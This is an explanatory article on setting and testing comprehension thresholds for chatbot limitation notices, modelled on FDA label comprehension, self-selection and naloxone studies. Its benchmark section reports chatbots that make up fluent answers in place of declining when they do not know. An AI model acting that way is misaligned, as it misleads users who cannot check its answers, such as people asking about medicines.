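# How many users may misunderstand an AI product's limits? Setting and testing comprehension thresholds for disclosures

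## What is a comprehension threshold, and why might an AI product need one?

Consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini show a short notice at the bottom of the screen, usually some version of "AI can make mistakes." Suppose a user takes this to mean that the program occasionally misspells a word. The user asks whether it is safe to take two medicines together and gets a fluent but false answer. The warning makes no difference, because the user sees no spelling mistakes in the answer and takes both medicines.

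The case is invented, but its wording and setting are ordinary. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) treated that wording as the standard notice in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, which tested warnings about AI health advice on 500 US adults. They also cite a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used general-purpose chatbots for health information or advice in the past year.

A *limitation disclosure* tells users what a product cannot do, what it does unreliably, or what they should not use it for. To find out whether people understand one, a developer has to show it to a sample of people, ask them questions about it, and count how many get the meaning right. A *comprehension threshold* is the share of that sample who must understand a message for the disclosure to pass. The threshold has to be set before the test, because otherwise almost any result can look good enough.

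Comprehension thresholds are best established for over-the-counter drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes requires a manufacturer to test a proposed label on consumers, and its *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) explains how. The manufacturer first lists its *communication objectives*, the messages a buyer must understand, and scores each one separately. Only the primary objectives, the messages with the most serious medical consequences, need a threshold. FDA sets no single figure for all drugs, because it wants each threshold to reflect how serious the message is.

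A measured rate can also exceed the threshold by chance, so FDA compares the threshold with the *lower bound*, the bottom of the 95% confidence interval around that rate. If 270 of 300 people understand a message, the measured rate is 90% and the interval runs from about 86% to 93%. The message would therefore pass an 85% threshold but fail a 90% one.

The same procedure is hard to apply to "AI can make mistakes" because the communication objective is unclear. The developer may mean that answers can contain false statements, that a false answer looks just like a true one, or that users should check anything medical before acting on it. Users could also take the sentence to be about misspellings, and a tester cannot mark that reading wrong until the developer decides what counts as right. Much of the case for thresholds, whatever the number, is that developers must write down what users have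 to understand before they can set one.

### From notice to action

For a notice to protect someone, that person has to notice it, understand it, believe it, apply it to their own case and act on it. Understanding is one of these steps, and any of them can fail on its own.

| Step | How it can fail with a chatbot notice | Does a comprehension test detect the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The user never looks at the small print under the chat | No. Participants have the text in front of them |
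| Understanding | The user takes "mistakes" to mean typing errors | Yes |
| Believing | The user grasps the warning but thinks it no longer holds for new models | No. Someone who doubts a label can still report correctly what it means |
| Applying | The user accepts that medical answers can be false, but does not think of a question about cough syrup as medical | In part. Participants judge cases about other people |
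| Acting | The user means to ask a pharmacist, is in a hurry, and doesn't | No |

FDA recommends questions that make people apply a drug label as well as repeat it. In one of its examples, Sally is pregnant and would like to take Drug X, and the participant has to decide whether that is okay and explain why. A correct answer shows that the participant can apply the warning to a described person. A real buyer has the harder task of recalling her own medical history and recognizing whether the warning applies to her. FDA calls her decision about whether the drug is right for her self-selection, and prefers to test it in a separate study.

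FDA states that label comprehension data "do not predict consumer behavior." To learn what people do with a drug, a manufacturer needs an actual use study, in which participants take it home. Zhou and colleagues similarly distinguish trust in AI, which is an attitude, from reliance on it, which is behavior. They cite a long record of risk communication research showing that informing people of a risk does not by itself change how they perceive it or what they do. In their experiment, fuller warnings lowered trust in chatbots but did not make people more confident about when to rely on one.

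A notice could pass its comprehension threshold and still fail most of the people it is meant for. Suppose users must get through five steps to benefit from a notice, one of which is understanding it, and 80% of those who reach each step get through it. Then about a third complete all five (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). If the developer rewrites the notice so that everyone understands it, the share rises only to 41%. These figures are made up, and real steps surely differ in difficulty.

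A threshold for understanding is useful mainly because misunderstandings usually come from a disclosure's wording, which the developer can find and fix before release. Misunderstanding also undermines every later step. A user who thinks the warning is about spelling can believe it, apply it and act on it, but will only proofread the answer.

### What users cannot learn from "can make mistakes"

Even a careful reader of the standard notice learns nothing about how often the mistakes come or what they look like. The size of that gap shows in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from a firm that compares AI models. It has 3,000 open-answer questions, by the count that Artificial Analysis gives in its methodology, and they cover business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A model can answer a question rightly, wrongly or in part,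 or it can decline to answer. The firm then sets aside the questions the model got right and works out what share of the rest it got wrong:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Artificial Analysis uses "hallucination rate" to mean how often a model guesses wrong instead of declining when it cannot answer a question correctly. A model that always declined in such cases would score 0%, and one that always gave a false answer would score 100%.

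Artificial Analysis published four of the rates below in October 2026, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and the two for GPT-6.2 in November, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. All six come from the models' high or maximum reasoning settings.

| Model | Developer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
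| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

Argon's 4% was the lowest rate of any model the firm had tested. The 59% is only the highest in these two posts, and other models may well do worse.

These figures give wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right, though they are easy to misread as a share of all answers. Argon got 48% of the questions right, so 4% of the remaining 52 is about two wrong answers per hundred questions. Carbon got 58% right and about five per hundred wrong. For Opus 5.5, the firm reports a net score of 48, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. With a guessing rate of 50%, that works out to roughly 65% right, 17% wrong and 17% partial or unanswered.

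Opus 5.5 answered many more questions correctly than Argon did, but it also gave about eight times as many wrong answers. A user would most like to know how far to trust an answer they are given. Excluding partial answers, about one in 25 of Argon's answers on this test was wrong, compared with about one in five of Opus 5.5's. The warning "AI can make mistakes" is true of both models, so users can't learn about this difference from it.

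None of this gives an everyday error rate, because the questions are hard and the firm dropped those that had become too easy when it moved to version 1.1. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of the launch announcement that OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% later the same day. Artificial Analysis reports 50% for the same model. A developer who wanted to replace the vague notice with a figure would have to choose among measures whose results differ by up to a factor of 25 and explain the choice to people unfamiliar with benchmarks.

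A sentence about the kind of mistake a chatbot makes might serve users better than a number. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that most evaluations reward correct answers and do not penalize wrong ones, which gives developers a reason to build models that attempt every question. Many users probably expect a chatbot to admit when it does not know a fact, as a person often will. A communication objective could address that expectation by stating that when the chatbot does not have the answer, it may make one up that looks like any other answer. A tester could score whether users understood that message, and someone who thought the notice was about typing errors would fail.

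### Why compare a chatbot with an over-the-counter drug?

A doctor who prescribes a drug asks about pregnancy and other medicines and sets the dose. People buy over-the-counter drugs "without a learned intermediary," as FDA puts it, so the label has to include what a doctor would have told them. US regulations therefore require wording "likely to be read and understood by the ordinary individual," explicitly including people of low comprehension.

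The user of a consumer chatbot is in much the same position. Nobody asks what the answer is for or points out that this is a poor question to bring to a chatbot, so the company has to explain the product's limits through text on a screen. (The comparison is weaker for AI tools that professionals use at work, where a trained person stands between the product and the patient or client.) Zhou and colleagues observe that people with health questions mostly lack the knowledge to check the answers. Their real decision may therefore be whether to ask a chatbot a given question at all, much like the choice a shopper makes in the pharmacy aisle before opening the box.

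However, a drug has a few fixed uses, which makes it easier to decide what to test. The manufacturer of a painkiller can list nearly everything a buyer must understand: what it treats, how much to take, how often, who should avoid it and when to stop. FDA's suggested primary objectives follow that list almost item by item. Nobody can write such a list for a chatbot. Zhou and colleagues needed five kinds of task to cover health alone, from questions about test results to company for lonely people, and the same program can also draft a lease or explain a tax form.

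A developer therefore has to choose what to test. It can test one general message, such as a warning that any answer may be made up, and leave users to work out what that means for their own question. Or it can test specific messages about the few uses where a false answer does the most harm, and accept that other uses get no specific warning. Drug labels offer no ready answer, because drug manufacturers seldom face this choice.

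Chatbots also change far more often than drugs. FDA lists events that may call for a new comprehension study of a drug already on sale, such as a new use, a new group of buyers, a new strength or a substantive change to the label. Between such events the drug stays the same. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and had replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, and the guessing rate rose from 50% to 59%. Google's models changed even faster. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) appeared on September 30, and four weeks later the firm was reporting on Carbon. Carbon's guessing rate was 11%, compared with 4% for Argon, although only selected users had access to either model at that stage.

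Neither change would require rewording "AI can make mistakes," because that sentence is vague enough to fit every rate in the table. A notice specific enough to help might be out of date within weeks. The developer's tests could then show that users understood the notice perfectly, even though it no longer described the product accurately.

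## How are over-the-counter drug labels tested on consumers?

A 1951 law divided drugs in the United States into prescription and nonprescription classes. A drug needs a prescription if it is too toxic or too difficult for people to use without a practitioner's supervision. Any other drug is nonprescription by default. A company that wants to sell a drug without a prescription therefore has to show FDA that people can take it safely using only the label as a guide.

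Federal law requires that ordinary people be likely to understand the label. A drug whose label falls short is "misbranded" and illegal to sell. FDA's regulation extends the requirement to people of low comprehension, but neither it nor the law sets a percentage. "Likely" could mean 51% or 95%, so FDA and the manufacturer have to settle on a figure for each of the most important messages. The law also requires that the label be likely to be understood under "customary conditions of purchase and use." Those conditions include shopping in a hurry with a headache, which FDA's comprehension studies do not try to reproduce.

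The method developed over about fifteen years. Louis Morris and colleagues described comprehension testing for over-the-counter labels in a 1998 journal article. In 1999, FDA issued the rule behind the Drug Facts label, the panel with fixed headings that now appears on over-the-counter packages. On September 25, 2006, FDA asked its Nonprescription Drugs Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, how to analyze and interpret consumer studies. It used the committee's advice in its 2010 guidance on label comprehension and in *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013). Both documents are recommendations, and a company may use another method that satisfies the law.

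FDA has not replaced either one, although manufacturers want it to. The industry's trade association has complained that FDA lacks clear criteria for which consumer studies are pivotal and what counts as success (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Stakeholders ask FDA for more clarity, predictability for nonprescription drugs*). In November 2025 Congress required FDA to publish guidance on how it approves nonprescription drugs. FDA agreed to draft it, according to its minutes of a December meeting with industry, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025). But as of October 20, FDA's running list, *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, had no 2026 entry on consumer studies.

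### Choosing the messages

Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Increasing Access to Nonprescription Drugs* (2026) is the transcript of a meeting the institute held with FDA. To illustrate the planning, a presenter from a firm that runs consumer studies described an invented drug called Loweritol, which lowers blood pressure. Users load capsules of the powdered drug into an inhaler once a day, preferably in the morning. The number of capsules depends on body weight. Loweritol does not work in people with cystic fibrosis, because of their thick mucus. It can cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure in people who take riociguat, a drug that widens the blood vessels of the lungs.

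A buyer could misunderstand nearly anything on the label and, for example, swallow the capsule. The company has to decide which mistakes matter most, because FDA wants the primary communication objectives to be the messages with the greatest clinical consequences. The presenter ranked the riociguat warning first. Few people take riociguat, but ignoring the warning could have extreme consequences, so the company might have to show that almost everyone heeds it. The cystic fibrosis warning and the instruction to take Loweritol in the morning could stay on the label with a low threshold or none, because someone with cystic fibrosis who takes it by mistake suffers little harm and an evening dose is only about 5% less effective.

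The ranking depends on what happens to a person who misunderstands the message, even if very few people are in that position. A developer who ranked a chatbot's limits by how many users they affect would probably produce a different list.

Secondary objectives cover less critical messages, such as advice to maintain a healthy diet while using the product. The company does not have to test the rest of the label, but it must list all its objectives before the study starts. Otherwise it could wait for the results and then claim that the messages that scored well were the important ones.

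### Rewording before the main study

The FDA expects a company to test and reword a label several times. In the early rounds, the company interviews people about different versions of the label and corrects both the label and the questionnaire, because a problem with either can lower scores.

Small changes to a label at this stage can make a large difference. One presenter at the Duke-Margolis meeting described an older aspirin label that put the warning about stomach bleeding inside the warning about alcohol. The presenter's lab gave the stomach bleeding warning its own heading and asked people about one version or the other. According to the presenter, correct answers about stomach bleeding improved by 100%. Many readers of the original label had evidently not taken in the warning.

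Once the wording is settled, the company runs the main study with a label as close as possible to the one that will appear on the product. The label normally has to follow the Drug Facts format. A company that wants to use a different format has to explain why and test its version against the standard one.

### The interview

A label comprehension study usually has 300 to 600 participants, whom the company recruits through market research sites around the country, according to a briefing document the FDA (2023) wrote for its advisers on the birth control pill Opill. These are convenience samples, so the confidence interval around a result accounts for chance but not for any bias in who took part.

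The company normally recruits from the general public, including people without the condition that the drug treats, because anyone may pick up the box, and someone who does not need a heartburn drug today may want one next year. The US Chamber of Commerce has asked FDA to explain how companies should interpret wrong answers from people who are unlikely ever to use the product. Advertisements for the study reveal nothing about the drug, so that participants do not learn about it beforehand.

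Each participant reads the label at their own pace, then answers an interviewer's questions. They can look back at the label as often as they like. The test doesn't need to measure memory, because a shopper also has the box in hand. FDA wants interviewers to tell participants beforehand that they may look back, but not to keep pointing them to the label.

A label is easier to understand in a test interview than in a store. Catlin and Brass (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, note that the interview questions cue people to particular information. Someone asked about pregnancy, for example, will look for the word "pregnant." Shoppers get no such cues, and many read very little of the label. In one study that Catlin and Brass cite, only 42% of people said they read everything on the label when they took an over-the-counter drug for the first time.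 A comprehension rate is therefore closer to an upper limit on how many buyers will understand the label than to an estimate of that number.

FDA also allows participants to fill in the questionnaire themselves. But a person who reads poorly may understand the label and then misread the question, which would count as a failure of the label. An interviewer who reads the questions aloud avoids that problem but may steer people toward the right answer through tone of voice or a helpful remark. FDA therefore wants trained interviewers who follow a script, including when they answer participants' questions. The company chooses between the two methods and has to give its reasons.

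Most of the questions are about invented people, such as Sally, who is pregnant and wants to take Drug X. In another of FDA's examples, Jennifer's son is 8 years old and weighs 52 pounds, and the participant must use the label to work out how many teaspoons to give him. Using invented people lets every participant judge every warning, since few people in a sample of 400 will be pregnant but all of them can say whether a pregnant woman should take the drug.

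### How to write the questions

A badly written question can make a confusing label look clear. Suppose 80% of participants understand a warning and the other 20% guess. If the question has two possible answers, half of the guessers get it right, and the measured rate is 90%:

measured rate = share who understand + ½ × share who guess

When a question has only two possible answers, participants who don't understand the label will still get it right about half the time by guessing. FDA's remedy is to ask them to explain each answer. For example, a participant who has decided whether John, who is diabetic, can take the drug must then say why, which someone who guessed will usually have trouble doing.

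Most of FDA's other rules for questions are also meant to keep people from scoring well without understanding the label, or to make wrong answers easier to interpret.

| Rule | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Do not offer "talk to a doctor" as a choice when it is the right answer | People who don't know choose it because it sounds responsible |
| Do not describe the correct action in the question. Ask what Joe should do about his rash, not whether he was right to stop the drug and see his doctor | The question gives the answer away |
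| Include "I don't know" among the choices | People guess because they feel they have to answer |
| Ask about one thing at a time | A wrong answer could be about either half of the question |
| Put no information in a question that helps with a later one | Participants learn from the questionnaire instead of the label |
| Use few multiple-choice questions | Picking an answer from a list is easier than producing one |
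| Do not ask people what they themselves would do | Their stated plans are poor evidence of behavior, and the study does not measure behavior |

Many drug warnings end by advising people to talk to a doctor, an answer that test participants may pick from a list whether or not they have read the label. FDA calls this problem social desirability and recommends an open question instead. A test of a chatbot notice would have the same problem with "check the answer with a professional," which almost anyone would pick from a list.

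Researchers sometimes break the rule against asking people about their own intentions. Catlin and Brass describe label comprehension studies that measure intentions as well as understanding. The studies they cite in favor of clearer liver warnings on acetaminophen (a common painkiller) include one that found more accurate "behavioral intentions." That result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because participants can infer the sensible answer from a clear warning.

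Even with fair questions, comprehension rates depend on how hard the questions are. At the Duke-Margolis meeting, a presenter said that her lab often tests the same warnings in three ways. It asks people roughly how many warnings the label has, then asks them to list the warnings, and then asks whether particular warnings are on the label. Some people leave warnings out of their lists even while reading from the package. A 90% threshold could be easy to reach with one of these tasks and out of reach with another, so a company has to specify the question along with the threshold.

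### Scoring the answers

Interviewers record people's answers word for word. Before the study begins, the company decides which answers count as correct and how to sort the open-ended ones into categories. If it later adds a category for an unexpected kind of answer, it has to document the change. FDA wants interviewers to ask people why they gave a wrong answer, since the reason often shows what to change on the label.

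A participant can answer correctly without understanding the label, or incorrectly despite understanding it. Suppose a participant correctly says that Sally, who is pregnant, should not take Drug X, but explains that pregnant women should never take any medicine. That reason did not come from the label. Another participant may give the wrong answer because they imagined that Sally had already spoken to her doctor. FDA acknowledges that mismatches happen in both directions and asks companies to analyze the recorded answers along with the percentages. Someone still has to decide how to count each case, and a few such decisions could determine whether a message close to its threshold meets it.

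Besides the rates, the final report has to describe how the company recruited people, what share of those screened took part, whom it excluded and why, and who dropped out. It also gives the rates separately for groups such as people with limited literacy, whom the company must recruit in adequate numbers.

### Would you take it yourself?

A woman may know that a label rules out people with liver disease but not think of her own hepatitis as liver disease. A *self-selection study* tests for this kind of mistake by asking participants whether they can use the drug themselves. The interviewer gives them the package and asks, "Is it okay for you to use this medication?" and then, "Why do you say that?"

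Researchers ask about a participant's medical history only after the participant has decided whether the drug is right for them, because asking earlier would show which warnings matter. A clinician may then take a full history or run tests to check whether the decision was correct. FDA does not accept "Would you buy it?" as a substitute for asking whether the drug is right for the participant, since people may decline a drug because of its price or buy it for someone else in the house.

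Each participant then falls into one of four groups, which FDA labels with letters. The numbers here come from a hypothetical study of 1,000 people, 40 of whom should not take the drug.

| | Drug is suitable for them | Drug is not suitable for them |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is okay for them | A = 900 (correct) | B = 20 (incorrect) |
| Says it is not okay for them | C = 60 (incorrect) | D = 20 (correct) |

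FDA gives three ways to turn this into a rate:

- Correct decisions among everyone: (A + D) ÷ (A + B + C + D) = 920 ÷ 1,000 = 92%
- Correct decisions among those who chose the drug: A ÷ (A + B) = 900 ÷ 920 = 98%
- Correct decisions among those who should not take it: D ÷ (B + D) = 20 ÷ 40 = 50%

The last rate is the deselection rate, the share of unsuitable people who correctly decline the drug. In this example, half of the people the drug could harm decided to take it, but there are so few of them that this hardly affects the other two rates. The same thing could happen when a developer tests a chatbot notice. If 4% of users have a question they should not bring to a chatbot, most of those users could wrongly decide to ask it while the overall score stayed above 90%.

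The 2013 guidance is the better source for the formula. FDA's 2023 briefing document gives the same formula but describes it as the proportion of unsuitable people who *incorrectly* chose the drug, which would be B ÷ (B + D). A rate of 90% would be good if it measured correct deselection but very bad if it measured incorrect selection. The rest of the document makes clear that FDA means correct deselection, which it calls the most critical endpoint.

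When FDA is concerned about a particular group, the company can recruit only people from that group, so the correct choice for every participant is not to use the drug. For Loweritol, the presenter suggested separate studies for people who take riociguat and people with cystic fibrosis, because a general sample would include very few of either. Companies find participants through advertisements, medical offices and pharmacy databases. They don't tell participants why they were chosen, because someone invited as a riociguat user would look for riociguat on the label.

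Some wrong decisions are reasonable. In FDA's example, a 54-year-old chooses a drug labeled for people 55 and older and, when asked why, says that they know the age limit but will turn 55 within a month. The company may count this decision as correct if it defined such exceptions in advance and recorded each case so that FDA can check it. It may also argue for an exception it had not foreseen, but must explain in the report why and how it applied the exception. The risk is that a company with a disappointing result has an incentive to find more exceptions.

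### Taking the drug home

In an *actual use study*, participants buy the drug and use it at home, usually for weeks or months. There is normally no comparison group. Researchers record whether people take the right dose at the right times, whether they stop or see a doctor when the label tells them to, what side effects they have, and sometimes whether the drug still works as well as it did on prescription.

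Loweritol would need all three studies for its dose alone. A comprehension study would show whether people understand that heavier people need more capsules. A self-selection study would show whether they can apply this to their own weight, and only an actual use study would show how many capsules they load. (The inhaler would also need a human factors study, in which researchers watch people handle the device.)

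Actual use studies only partly reproduce ordinary use. Participants sign a consent form, keep a diary and talk to a study nurse, and FDA notes that the diary and interviews can act as reminders that ordinary buyers would not get. Researchers also have to stop anyone the drug could harm from taking it, so they can record that such a person chose the drug, but not whether or how the person would have used it.

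### High scores on single messages

Catlin and Brass reviewed nearly twenty years of research on the Drug Facts label. People did well when asked about one statement at a time. In a study of omeprazole, a heartburn drug, 95% understood that the dose was one tablet, and 91% that they should take it for 14 days in a row. For lovastatin, which lowers cholesterol, more than 90% understood what the drug was for, how much to take and how often. Scores were about as high for the drug's warnings about pregnancy, liver disease and muscle pain.

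The results were worse when people had to combine several statements. In an actual use study of omeprazole, 19% of participants did not meet all six of the label's conditions for choosing the drug, and 21% did not follow the recommended course. Of 209 people who thought they could start taking lovastatin right away, FDA's reviewers found that only 3 were right on every condition.

Part of the drop is arithmetic. If people got each of six conditions right 90% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, only 53% would get all six right. To reach the 81% in the omeprazole study, they would need to get each condition right about 96.5% of the time. Separate 90% thresholds therefore allow a large share of people to get at least one condition wrong. The lovastatin conditions also required facts that were not on the label, such as the buyer's LDL cholesterol level, so clearer wording would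 not have helped someone who had never had the blood test that measures it.

For a chatbot, this suggests that a notice with one message will test much better than a notice with six, even if each is equally clear. It also suggests that a developer who tests six messages separately should report how many people understood all of them.

Some mistakes do little harm, though, and Catlin and Brass argue that researchers should judge wrong answers by their clinical importance. At the Duke-Margolis meeting, a presenter discussed an older actual use study of a statin, the same type of drug as lovastatin. The label was meant for people with a 5% to 20% risk of heart disease over ten years, but many of the people who chose the drug were outside that range. FDA cited this poor self-selection as one reason for rejecting the drug. Yet the presenter's model estimated that these choices would have prevented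 about 33,000 cardiovascular events per million users, partly because most of the high-risk people were taking nothing at all. This was not an observed result, but it shows that the share of people who disobey a label can be a poor measure of harm.

Surveys of people who use drugs already on sale are less comforting. Catlin and Brass cite one in which only about 24% of people taking products with acetaminophen knew both that their product contained it and that they should not take two such products together. In another, 54% of people who bought one class of heartburn drug did not meet the conditions on its label. Some buyers also discount what they read because they believe a drug sold without a prescription cannot do much harm.

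Catlin and Brass recommend more help from pharmacists and from interactive technology, which, unlike a printed label, can respond to the buyer's own situation. Since May 2025, an FDA rule has allowed a company whose label is not enough by itself to propose an extra step that buyers must complete, such as answering questions in an app or by telephone. The same drug can remain available by prescription for people who cannot complete the step.

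## How is the threshold set, and how does the severity of misuse change it?

The more harm a misunderstanding could do, the higher the threshold. FDA gives the example of a hormonal contraceptive whose label tells people not to use it if they have ever had breast cancer. The hormone can help some breast cancers come back, so FDA suggests a threshold of 90% for that warning.

FDA's briefing document on Opill also gives the usual thresholds.

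| What the study measures | Usual threshold |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the most important messages | 90% |
| Deselection, among people who should not use the drug | 90%, or higher or lower depending on the risk |
| Self-selection, among the general public | 85% |
| Understanding of secondary messages | None |

Each figure applies to the lower bound. (One page of the briefing document refers to a 90% confidence interval. The rest of it uses 95%, as does the 2010 guidance.)

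FDA doesn't explain why it sets a lower threshold for general self-selection than for deselection. It's probably because many wrong decisions in a general study are harmless, such as when someone who could safely take the drug turns it down. In a deselection study, everyone who decides wrongly has chosen a drug that could hurt them.

### Why 90%?

When FDA's outside advisers met in September 2006, their agenda included weighing the harm from people wrongly choosing a drug against the benefit to people who choose it correctly, according to *Advisory Panel Meeting Menu Includes Self-Selection Risk/Benefit Evaluation* in the trade newsletter The Tan Sheet. The newsletter's summary of the outcome, *NDAC Calls For Predefined Endpoints In Consumer Behavior Trials*, reports that the committee wanted companies to agree on endpoints with FDA before each study, but it gives no percentage.

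In an April 2009 draft of its comprehension guidance, FDA proposed a target of 90% or more for primary messages, higher for the most serious ones, and 80% or more for secondary messages. It gave no reason for either number and dropped both from the final version in August 2010. FDA still described 90% as typical in 2023, so the figure seems to have survived as a custom.

To show that 90% is better than 85%, the FDA would need to know how many more people get hurt when comprehension falls by five points. Nobody seems to have measured this. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of rules and official formats for medicine information. None directly showed a reduction in medication errors, side effects, hospital stays or deaths.

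A company could compare its label with an existing one instead of setting a threshold. *Sponsors Should Use Comparator Arms In Behavior Studies*, in The Tan Sheet, reported that some of the 2006 advisers wanted more of these comparisons. But a comparison only shows which label is clearer, and both may be too confusing to rely on.

### How many people does a study need?

To clear a 90% threshold with the lower bound of a 95% confidence interval, a company that tests 300 people needs 281 correct answers, or 93.7%. With 710 people it needs 655, or 92.3%. The margin shrinks in larger studies because chance affects their results less. Under this rule, a message that exactly 90% of the public understands will pass no more than 2.5% of the time.

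The company therefore has to guess how well people will understand the label before it can decide how many to recruit. A standard formula gives the approximate number:

people needed = [1.96 × √(T × (1 − T)) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))]² ÷ (p − T)²

T is the threshold and p is the share of the public who really understand the message. The 1.96 comes from the 2.5% risk of passing a label that only just reaches the threshold. The 0.84 gives a label that deserves to pass an 80% chance of doing so, and 1.28 in its place gives a 90% chance. FDA accepts anything from 80% to 90%. For a 90% threshold, the formula gives these numbers:

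| True comprehension rate | People needed for an 80% chance of passing | People needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 6,870 | 9,116 |
| 92% | 1,666 | 2,189 |
| 93% | 716 | 931 |
| 95% | 239 | 301 |
| 97% | 110 | 133 |

The exact intervals that FDA uses give slightly different numbers. The required sample size depends mostly on the gap between the true comprehension rate and the threshold. Raising the true rate from 93% to 95% cuts the sample by two thirds, so a company may do better to spend its money on rewording the label than on recruiting more people.

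The table covers one message, but a label usually has several primary messages that must all pass. If eight messages each have an 80% chance of passing and their results are independent, all eight pass only 17% of the time. Results on one label are usually related, so the real chance is higher. Opill's maker planned for 475 people and assumed that 92.5% would answer correctly, which gives each message slightly less than an even chance of clearing 90%.

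FDA does not ask for a stricter confidence interval when every message has to pass, because passing one message by chance does not make up for failing another. A company would need a stricter interval if it could claim success for whichever messages passed, since each extra message would be another chance to pass by luck.

### Can a threshold keep up with severity?

Thresholds vary much less than the harms from misunderstanding. In the 2009 draft, the targets run from 80% for secondary messages to up to 95% for primary ones, so the share of people who may misunderstand falls by at most a factor of four, from 20% to 5%. The harms range from a missed piece of diet advice to a fatal drug interaction.

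A 99% threshold would better match the severity of the worst harms, but it is very hard to test. Even with no wrong answers, a company would need 368 participants to pass. If the true comprehension rate were 99.5%, it would need about 2,600 for an 80% chance of passing. In any large group, a few people will also misspeak or lose concentration, however clear the label is. When the harm is that serious, a separate study of the people at risk is probably more useful than a higher threshold for the general public.

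A company and its regulator can also account for severity by not averaging scores across messages. Yang and colleagues describe a pilot label for a birth control pill that contains two hormones. Among 163 people, 10 of the label's 11 primary messages scored at least 95%, but the warning for people who have had a blood clot scored 89%. Reporting only the average would hide this weaker result for a warning about a dangerous condition. Yang and colleagues conclude that success criteria should weight messages by how critical they are, instead of counting how many passed.

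### The naloxone study

FDA's own study of naloxone shows how these rules work. Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses, which killed 42,249 people in the United States in 2016, twice as many as in 2010. At the time, people could get it only by prescription or through special programs. Barbara Cohen, a social scientist at FDA, told Oakes (2020), in *FDA’s Cohen on OTC naloxone labeling study*, that small companies had said the cost of consumer studies kept them from applying to sell it over the counter. FDA therefore wrote a model label and hired contractors to test it, which it had never done before. An FDA team that had not run the study reviewed the results in FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study*.

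The label has five steps, each with a small picture:

1. Check whether the person has the signs of an overdose.
2. Give a dose.
3. Call 911 immediately.
4. Watch the person, and give another dose every two to three minutes until they are fully awake or help arrives.
5. Stay until help arrives.

Between May and August 2018, the contractors interviewed 710 people. Of these, 430 used opioids or knew someone who did, 140 were teenagers aged 15 to 17, and 140 were adults from the general public. The contractors recruited enough people with limited literacy to make up about a third of the sample.

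A rescuer has to do the steps in order, but questions about hypothetical people would have tested them one at a time. The interviewers therefore began with a "cognitive walkthrough". Each participant imagined using the product on a friend and described aloud what they would do, while the interviewer marked off the steps on a checklist. The interviewers then asked about hypothetical cases, following each question with "Why do you say that?"

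FDA set eight primary objectives and gave calling 911 the highest threshold, 90%. A person given naloxone still needs an ambulance. If they wake up, they may stop breathing again, because naloxone can wear off before the opioid does. If they don't wake up, they may have taken something that naloxone cannot reverse, or may have a different medical emergency.

The threshold was 85% for the other four steps and for a combined score on the first three. It was 80% for knowing what the product is for and for recognizing an overdose, because FDA judged these important but less so than the steps. The review gives no calculation for these thresholds.

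| Objective | Threshold | Measured rate | Lower bound | Strictly correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call 911 immediately | 90% | 90.3% | **87.9%** | 85.1% |
| Check for an overdose | 85% | 95.8% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| Give a dose | 85% | 98.2% | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| Repeat doses | 85% | 93.8% | 91.8% | 70.4% |
| Stay until help arrives | 85% | 91.1% | 88.8% | 73.8% |
| First three steps together | 85% | 81.1% | **78.0%** | 79.7% |
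| Use for an opioid overdose | 80% | 96.5% | 94.9% | 60.1% |
| Signs of an overdose | 80% | 94.5% | 92.6% | 90.3% |

Six objectives passed, and the two with lower bounds in bold missed. For calling 911, 641 of 710 people gave a correct or acceptable answer, which is above 90% but 14 short of the 655 the label needed. For the first three steps together, the count was 576, and the label needed 623.

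### What counts as a correct answer?

The measured rates in the table include both "correct" and "acceptable" answers. If only correct answers counted, as in the last column, three objectives would have passed instead of six.

The biggest gap is for what the product treats. Of the 710 participants, 427 gave a strictly correct answer and another 258 gave an acceptable one. The message passes its 80% threshold easily if both count and misses by about 20 points if only the first does. (The strict figures for checking and for giving a dose are identical in every group that FDA reports, so one of them may be a copying error.)

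The contractors wrote most of the scoring rules in advance. They scored the answer, then the reason the participant gave, and combined the two. For repeating doses and staying with the person, they also looked at the walkthrough, so someone who got the question wrong but had mentioned the step earlier could still receive an "acceptable." Some combinations had no fixed score. For example, a wrong answer followed by a correct reason could be scored correct, acceptable or incorrect, and the scorers decided after the interviews.

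Counting acceptable answers is reasonable when the missing detail does little harm. Someone who says that naloxone is for "a drug overdose" without mentioning opioids might give it to a person who has overdosed on a sedative that it does not reverse. FDA's clinical reviewer notes that this does no harm as long as the rescuer also calls 911. Being similarly imprecise about when to call 911 could lead to a death, and FDA told the contractors to score that message conservatively.

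A chatbot developer would face the same kind of decision. If the communication objective is that the chatbot may make up an answer, some participants will say only that "it can be wrong sometimes." Counting that response as correct might raise the comprehension rate by 30 percentage points. Before the test, the developer should decide whether to count it by asking whether a person who understood only that much would still be misled by a false answer.

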